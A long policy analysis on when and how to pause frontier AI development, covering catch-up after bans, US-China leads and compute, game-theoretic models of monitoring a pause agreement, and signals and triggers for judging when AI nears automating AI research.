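Prohibition is closer to an AI pause, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully lifted the ban in 1933. Industry became more efficient in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so one might have expected American producers to return with much lower costs. AI Impacts couldn't find good data on costs, but it found that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in prices.

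Governments rarely lift a restriction so completely. The US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the next year. The rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. People who want lighter regulation of nuclear power hope to cut construction costs to a tenth, back to 1960s levels. If nuclear power could rejoin its 1960s trend, they would expect plants to be about a million times cheaper.

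A reader suggested another case, the treaty limits on warships between the world wars. The US Navy expanded greatly after the treaties lapsed, and aircraft had improved a lot in the meantime. AI Impacts looked for data on fleet sizes but found none that were accurate even to within a factor of two. The war would also have led the United States to build many ships even if there had never been a treaty.

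AI Impacts concludes that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump back to its old path. This is a reason to doubt full catch-up, but weak evidence about how much partial catch-up to expect, because very few technologies have gone through a ban that later ended. AI may also differ from most other technologies. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog pointed out that the main obstacle for many technologies is research on the technology itself, while for AI it might be compute, which gets cheaper during a pause.

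A pause would slow chip progress somewhat, because AI companies buy a large share of the world's most advanced chips. If they ordered fewer, chip makers would have less reason to expand. Demand for existing AI agents would make up for some of the lost orders, and probably for more of them now than in 2023.

### When catch-up could cancel the whole delay

Some supporters of a slowdown reply that slowing AI delays it directly, while catch-up is a side effect of that delay, so anyone who thinks catch-up outweighs the delay should have to show why. One forum commenter adds that rapid AI progress has caused companies to build more chip factories and power plants. Speeding AI up to prevent an overhang of chips could therefore create more chips.

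As far as the arrival date is concerned, the reply is mostly right. Catch-up would cancel the entire delay only if

- chips, algorithms and every other important input kept growing at their normal rate during the pause,
- companies lost nothing by missing a year of experience with large training runs,
- the restriction ended suddenly, and
- companies could use everything they had stored before AI reached the threshold.

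A brief ban on large training runs, some years before the threshold, comes closest to meeting these conditions, especially if it allows algorithmic research to continue. A ban that also covers research doesn't meet the first condition, and a late halt doesn't meet the last, at least for the delay in reaching the threshold.

But catch-up doesn't have to cancel the delay to make an early pause counterproductive, as the example with a retained share of 0.25 shows.

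Governments can reduce the loss by ending a pause gradually. Stein-Perlman recommends planning what will follow a limit on training compute before imposing it, and suggests raising the limit slowly or auditing training runs for safety, rather than letting the limit expire. If companies may go no faster than 1.25 times normal speed after the 12-month pause in the example, the 12-month late stage takes 9.6 months instead of 3. Safety researchers lose 2.4 late months, so the pause is worthwhile if a late month is worth less than five early ones. But the speed limit has to hold throughout the late stage, so a government that relies on an early pause may still have to restrain companies near the threshold.

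## Rivals, leads and the incentive to break an agreement

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Its *lead* is how much time it is ahead by, and it can spend that time on safety only once. If a company with an eight-month lead pauses for six months, well before the automation threshold, and nobody changes speed afterwards, it will have only two months of lead left at the threshold.

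This makes an early pause more expensive than the net-gain formula suggests. Suppose the developer would otherwise spend its whole lead on a pause just before the threshold. In the running example, a six-month early pause adds 6 units of safety work and loses 9 to catch-up. The three months of delay that survive also use up three months of the lead, which would have been worth another 9 units in a late pause. The full loss is 12 units instead of 3. In symbols, the change in safety work is

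$$D\,a_e-(1-r)\,D\,a_l-r\,D\,a_l = D\,(a_e-a_l)$$

Each month a developer pauses early leaves it one less month to pause late, because either the developer or its rival catches up. The retained share therefore doesn't affect the comparison. An early pause is worthwhile only if early months are more productive than late ones, unless the developer wouldn't actually have paused late or its rivals slow down too.

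A restriction that slows everyone equally doesn't use up anyone's lead. If all companies work at half speed, a rival six months behind needs a year to get to where the leader is now. A US law could slow American companies equally, but it would still use up their lead over China. Fudan University describes a report that proposes a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together and others can verify it. The report argues that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI much safer.

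### How far ahead the leaders are

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that pauses alone can therefore do so for a few months at most before US rivals catch up, while a national rule could allow a pause as long as the US lead over China.

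A commenter on that post explains why a careful company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose things go well 80 per cent of the time if the careful company develops AI quickly, but only 60 per cent of the time if someone else does. A pause that raised the careful company's figure to 90 per cent would be worth taking only if the chance of losing the lead were below one in three.

Other estimates of the US lead over China are similar to Amodei's. Lifland and colleagues put it at four to eight months, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* at six to nine. Estimates based on benchmarks are less consistent. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long models that anyone can download take to match the scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind proprietary models.

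The same model looks much weaker on the latest Artificial Analysis index, where it ranks twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It ranked fourth before the index added harder engineering and research tasks in October. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 thinks the new tests expose a gap that older benchmarks missed (*美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 2026). A government that planned to use up its whole lead would have trouble knowing whether that lead was three months or twelve.

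### What a compute advantage adds

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), or seven times according to Freedom Frequency. Parrack argues that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months, because it would let US companies slow down and still keep up with China.

Any single company has a smaller advantage, since several companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that one leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because running twice as many experiments at once doesn't double progress when researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next.

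These two figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as Gan also assumes. With exponents of 0.45 or 0.78, taken from other estimates, the same compute would make research 1.8 or 2.7 times as fast.

On Parrack's figures, the US company could match its Chinese rival's speed with under 30 per cent of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. It could also rebuild a lead after using it up. At 1.9 times the rival's speed, the company would take just under seven months to regain a lead equal to six months of the rival's progress. If it used only twice the rival's compute, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and rebuilding that lead would take over a year. So the company could pause early and still have a lead at the threshold if there is enough time in between to rebuild it, but after a late pause there may be no time to do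 so.

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail:

- **China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** If the leading Chinese company has half of China's AI compute, pooling would cut the US company's advantage from 3.5 times to 1.75 and its speed advantage from 1.9 to about 1.3.
- **Export controls might fail during a slowdown.** Doubling the Chinese company's chips would have the same effect as pooling in that example.
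- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** This is easy to imagine when estimates of the lead differ so much. If China then had AI that made research twice as fast, that alone would cancel a 1.9-fold advantage from compute.

Parrack notes that even if the two countries' AI were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. That might protect the United States from China, but it wouldn't make either country's AI easier to control.

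Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

### Slowing a rival that copies the leader

US companies have much more compute than Chinese companies but lead by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China develops with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They argue that governments should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not how large it is today.

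Slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy, which is why Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. *America First*, an essay on AI policy, also calls it plausible that coordinated pacing in the United States would slow open models elsewhere.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out what these estimates imply about copying. A follower makes progress $a$ each month through its own research and also closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap by copying. If the leader stops when the gap is $G_0$, the follower catches up after

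$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. Copying is fast at first and fades as the gap closes, leaving the follower to do the last part through its own slower research. If it would take 12 months to close a six-month lead, copying must supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. For a four-month lead the figure is 94 per cent, and for an eight-month lead it is 58. A follower that copied nothing would simply catch up in the length of the lead.

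US companies can lengthen their lead by making copying harder. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 before the follower overtakes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.4 months. 祁 writes that American companies are already trying to stop their capabilities from spreading, and the commenter who discussed Amodei's incentives thinks these efforts are one reason Chinese companies are falling behind.

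Better protection has a side effect, though. The less Chinese companies can copy, the less an American slowdown slows them.

Copying also weakens the case for saving the whole lead for later. A company that goes at full speed with poor security may have a very capable model stolen, and lose most of its lead as a result. Lifland and colleagues point out that if security is bad but improving, slowing down early could leave the United States with more time for delay later. Parrack makes the same argument and thinks AI companies will probably need help to protect themselves from a foreign state.

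### When only the leader slows down

Gan also simulates what happens to the global risk of catastrophe if the leader restrains itself while a follower six months behind continues at full speed:

| What the leader does | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Keeps 5% of compute in capability research and 25% in safety | 41% |
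| Keeps its own monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% |

A risk ceiling and a waiting period both make the leader's own development safer. When the model includes no rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the waiting period lowers it to 68 per cent. But both slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when AI systems are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to catch up. The world then has two very dangerous AI programmes for longer.

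This weakens the main argument for a waiting period, that it slows companies most when time is most valuable. If rivals don't adopt the same rule, a late slowdown may be worse than none. The best time for the leader to begin a 12-month pause is the start of an 18-month full-speed takeoff. When Gan stretches that takeoff to 36 months, the best start moves to month 14.8, and even the best pause leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 29 per cent in the 18-month case.

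These figures assume that all danger ends once either country reaches TED-AI, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's takeoff continues instead, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent. A country that uses up its lead is still in danger if a less careful rival later builds the same technology.

### What each country gains from an agreement

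If both countries pause, the leader keeps its lead. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe, assuming the danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI. If only the leader paused for that long, the follower would overtake it halfway through.

People who want slower AI development disagree about how to achieve it. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland would pause first and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

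Gan models the agreement itself as a game between two governments, a leader and a follower. Each agrees to stop capability research and continue safety research, and each can then secretly break its promise. The payoffs, which are illustrative, are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

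To get these numbers, Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to strategic control, and the two countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore $0.9\times(1+2)-0.2=2.5$. Gan says the values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

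The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring can change that if it exposes a secret programme soon enough for the other country to respond. Suppose inspectors have a steady chance of finding a breach, averaging $m$ findings a month, and the other country has $w$ months before it is too late. A country caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. One that escapes detection gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

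$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5,\quad\text{that is, if } mw\ge 0.383.$$

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, so $m$ must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of finding a breach in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a cheat has a lot to lose. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

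Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the number of findings it produces a month, so neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if there are at least 6.9 months to respond.

Assuming an equal division of control may be too optimistic. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperation, and the agreement is viable for only 2.9 months. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. A pause that freezes the American lead is that kind of deal unless it gives China something else in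 return.

### Why growing compute makes cheating quicker

The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause, even while both countries comply. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's model both countries' compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it closes the same gap faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

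Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive as the pause continues. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. A fixed inspection standard could fail even earlier. Finding a breach within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before the breach was found.

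Gan tests how long a planned 36-month pause would remain viable under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is viable |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never viable |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
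| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never viable |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months and the follower matches safety research | 31.7 |

At around month 32, the planned end of the pause is so close that a cheat can't catch up before the leader restarts anyway.

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's calculation, it cuts the risk under mutual restraint by about a third, from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, and the countries can manage with 5.4 months to respond. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement still gains time if that raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

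A longer takeoff barely changes how long the agreement lasts, partly because Gan again assumes that the follower starts 12 months from catching up. But three years of mutual restraint leave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe with a 36-month takeoff, compared with 2 per cent with the shorter one. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower's weaker safety research, so bringing that research up to the leader's level helps much more in this case.

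Overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first if it restarts after the full 36 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is much slower. Breaking the agreement would benefit a government only if it could use a temporary lead to do something important, such as disable its rival's AI programme.

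### Breaches close to the automation threshold

A later agreement leaves less time to respond to a breach because a cheating country has less work left to do. Gan considers two equally capable countries that pause at the Automated Coder, where a cheating country would need 18 months at full speed to reach TED-AI. If a breach becomes decisive when that country reaches TED-AI, the agreement is viable for 22.8 months.

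If the two countries instead pause halfway to TED-AI, the rest of the way takes only three months at full speed, so deterrence needs four times as much monitoring as with a 12-month window. At Gan's prices, that much monitoring costs more than twice what either country gains from cooperation, so the agreement can't start unless the price falls by more than half.

The prize for cheating is probably larger near the threshold too, since the winner could soon have far more capable AI. But governments may also be more afraid of a race. Changing the payoffs in Gan's main example shows how these pull in opposite directions:

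| Change in what governments expect | Response time needed | Last viable month |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Strategic control is worth twice as much | 8.9 months | about 11 |
| A race carries a 50% risk instead of 40% | 4.9 months | about 28 |
| Both | 6.1 months | about 22 |

A modest increase in fear can therefore offset a much larger prize. But the table keeps the original example's 12-month catch-up time, so it doesn't show that a late agreement would be easy. Near the threshold, a government might want an agreement more but have too little time to enforce it.

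Too much fear of a race can also undermine an agreement. If a race carries more than about a 53 per cent risk in the original example, a country that discovers a breach is better off staying paused than joining in. The other side knows this, so the threat to restart no longer deters it. When Gan uses the 80 per cent risk from a race in the takeoff model, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is then viable until month 10.4. With a much lower risk of 28 per cent, governments gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

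The late pause in *AI 2040* would last five years, compared with three in Gan's main example. Stopping compute growth would keep the follower's catch-up time from falling, and cheaper inspections would let governments cope with a shorter one. Governments would need to start on both long before the pause, because they can't build an inspection system or renegotiate chip production in the few months that a late breach might take.

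## Telling when AI is close to automating AI research

A company or government that saves its pause for the last months before the automation threshold has to know when those months have come. Nobody can observe the threshold in advance, so people have to judge how close it is from the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up researchers, how much research AI does alone, and how fast new models are improving.

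### Task length, uplift and automated work

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these signals, but it has become much less precise as models improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, meaning it would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the time horizon doubles every four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than 14 months.

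METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. But even an exact measurement of AI's time horizon wouldn't tell us when an Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows how long a time horizon it needs. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by more than six months.

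Uplift is closer to what matters, but estimates of it vary widely. In August Lifland and colleagues cited a METR study of software developers that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. The METR figure is probably too low, because developers who relied on AI were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The Anthropic figure is probably too high. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, and said that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

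These disagreements have a large effect on forecasts. Kokotajlo's simple method assumes that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20 and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. If uplift in August 2026 was $u$, the wait in months is

$$5\,\log_2\frac{20-1}{u-1}$$

His own estimate of 2 gives May 2028. Putting in 1.2 gives May 2029, and putting in 4 gives September 2027.

The share of research that AI does without people is an imperfect signal, even though the threshold is the point where that share reaches essentially all of it. Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research AI has automated, and extending the trend puts full automation in late 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues. But counting tasks gives a routine test the same weight as a decision about what to train next. Near full automation, small increases in the share can also mean large increases in speed.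 If AI did its part instantly and nothing else limited research, going from 90 to 95 per cent automation would double the speed, and going from 95 to 99 per cent would multiply it by five.

Revenue growth can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had come to account for more of the total.

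### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about any company's progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

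METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

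METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, it makes progress $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, times as fast. The ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.4. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, the central figure falls below about 1.4.

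For AI to double the overall pace, it must speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

1. Capability comes from both larger training runs and better software. If only software progress has sped up, it must be going more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
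2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, speeding up software progress by two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which seems to support this. But the calculation assumes that compute for experiments did not also grow faster, and Tadepalli disputes that assumption.

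METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety,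 which could have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

One large jump in capability can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's capability score normally rises by one point a month, and one unusually large model adds an extra six points. The score rises by 18 points that year instead of 12, which looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration, but the next year's progress may be no faster than before.

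Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Claude Mythos, with little change in pace otherwise, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models alone. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and they continue the faster trend after the jump. If he is right, people who see only public models will notice an acceleration late.

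Sceptics such as the technology writer Ramez Naam have also questioned whether the jump was as large as Anthropic's scores suggest. A company may tune its models to the benchmarks in its own index. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's own scores are the better guide. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

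*Decrypt* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organisation.

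However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that *The News International* reported in late November. Both statements could be true, since AI might contribute a lot to each new model while harder problems keep the overall pace steady, or the situation might have changed within a few weeks. A regulator couldn't tell which explanation is right from these statements, and would need both companies to measure progress in the same way.

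### Forecasts that moved by years

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder changed greatly during 2026. The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought it had an even chance of arriving:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

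Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April change, including new models, a better version of METR's data, and their conclusion that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. These reasons are defensible, but a government that had used Kokotajlo's first forecast to schedule a late pause would have set it two years after his August date.

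In November the forecasters revised their forecasts again because of METR's assessment, and all of them now expected the later milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The forecasters' most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November.

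Forecasts based on the same evidence still differ by more than a year. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date. Extrapolating recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028.

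Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when AI takes longer. A single pause on a fixed date is likely to have one of these flaws.

### The chance of pausing at the right time

Suppose a government schedules a six-month pause centred on the date when it expects AI to reach the automation threshold. The pause covers the true date, meaning the date without a pause, only if the forecast is wrong by no more than three months in either direction. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ months, the chance that a pause of $L$ months covers it is

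$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{L}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of forecast error | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 68% | 95% | over 99% |
| 6 months | 38% | 68% | 95% |
| 12 months | 20% | 38% | 68% |
| 24 months | 10% | 20% | 38% |

If the forecast has a standard deviation of 12 months, the six-month pause has a 20 per cent chance of covering the date when AI reaches the threshold. There is a 40 per cent chance that AI reaches the threshold before the pause begins, and a 40 per cent chance that it does so after the pause ends. Cutting the standard deviation to three months would improve the chance of success as much as extending the pause to 24 months.

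Current forecasts are even less certain than that. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 months. A six-month pause centred on his median would have had roughly a one in six chance of covering the true date. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is far too wide for timing a pause.

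A pause can be useful even if it doesn't cover the exact date. In the running example, safety work is three times as productive throughout the last 12 months before the threshold. If a government aimed to start the pause in the middle of that stage, and its timing error had a standard deviation of 12 months, it would have a 38 per cent chance of starting within the stage, a 31 per cent chance of starting too early and a 31 per cent chance of starting too late.

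A pause that starts in the late stage adds 18 units of safety work. One that starts too early loses 3 units after catch-up, and one that starts after the threshold adds nothing to the work done beforehand. The expected gain is therefore $0.38\times18-0.31\times3$, or about 6 units, a third of what perfect timing would achieve. If the standard deviation were three months, the expected gain would be about 17 units.

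By this count, starting too early looks slightly worse than starting too late if there is only one pause. But an early pause may leave a chance to pause again, and the second pause could add the full 18 units. If that chance is more than one in six, starting too early is better. For a company that pauses alone with a six-month lead, the chance must be more than one in three, because the first pause leaves it only three months of lead to use.

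A pause that starts too late can also increase the risk, as it does in Gan's main scenario when the pause begins in the last month of takeoff. Starting too early does much less harm. Even in the version of the model where waiting helps most, starting a 12-month pause nine months before the best moment gives up only about three percentage points of risk reduction. This is a reason to start early when the date is uncertain, as long as an early pause doesn't rule out a later one.

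### Choosing a trigger

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce because nobody has to measure anything, and a company can't avoid it by hiding results. But the date stays the same when new evidence arrives, unless someone has the power to change it, and the forecasts above show how soon a sensible date can become a bad one. Companies that know the date can also rush to finish training runs before it.

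A pause triggered by a capability threshold would come sooner if progress sped up, unlike a pause set for a fixed date. But somebody has to build a model before anyone can test it, so a threshold set at full automation would come too late. Regulators would have to choose a lower threshold and decide how much warning they need. With a measure as imprecise as METR's time horizon was in March, they could easily be wrong by a year. A company could also delay or weaken its own tests.

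A trigger based on the measured speed of AI progress responds directly to takeoff, but it lags because speed has to be measured over a past period. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every four months and auditors average it over the past year. By the time their average has doubled, the current speed is almost five times what it used to be, and they have detected the doubling about five months late. Averaging over three months would reduce the lag to about six weeks, but a company may release too few models in that time to give a reliable result.

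Anthropic's safety policy partly avoids this lag. Its threshold applies when the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, though less than twofold. But according to Brinsa, a fuller version that METR read in private gave a central estimate of just under twofold, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

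In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. An estimate of 1.9 with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the true figure is above 2, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

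On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An early warning should work this way, since waiting for proof would use up the time that a pause needs. But outsiders can't check a company's expectations of models that don't exist yet, and a company that wanted to keep going could lower its expectations. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among its policy changes.

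A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the company. If the company can't make a convincing case, it has to stop, so uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more development. This trigger doesn't need a forecast, and it could stop a dangerous model that appeared well before anyone expected it.

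The AI Futures Project's side of the debate objects that such a rule does too little early on and leaves all the slowing down to the end. Companies can keep going at full speed as long as each model passes, and Westover warns that they may be unable to slow down when they need to. A series of acceptable safety cases could bring a company right up to the threshold with no time left to solve the next model's problems. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They therefore want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, before such a system exists.

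A safety case also depends on its reviewers' judgement. If they accept weak evidence, the company never has to stop, and if they demand near certainty, the rule may amount to an immediate pause. An immediate pause could be the right policy, but choosing it openly would be clearer.

Regulators could combine several warning signals to decide when to pause. Suppose each of three independent signals has a 60 per cent chance of giving a warning in time and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Pausing when any one signal gives a warning would work in time 94 per cent of the time, with a 27 per cent chance of a false alarm. Waiting for two signals lowers those figures to 65 and 3 per cent. Real signals would do worse, because they often rely on the same benchmarks and the same company's data. Still, if regulators could pause again after a false alarm, acting on a single credible warning makes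 more sense than waiting for all the signals to agree.

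## Political support for early and late pauses

Whoever has the authority to order a pause will have different reasons to refuse at different times. Years before the automation threshold, the evidence of danger is weak. Close to the threshold, the evidence is stronger, but by then AI earns its developers enormous sums and governments treat it as a source of national power.

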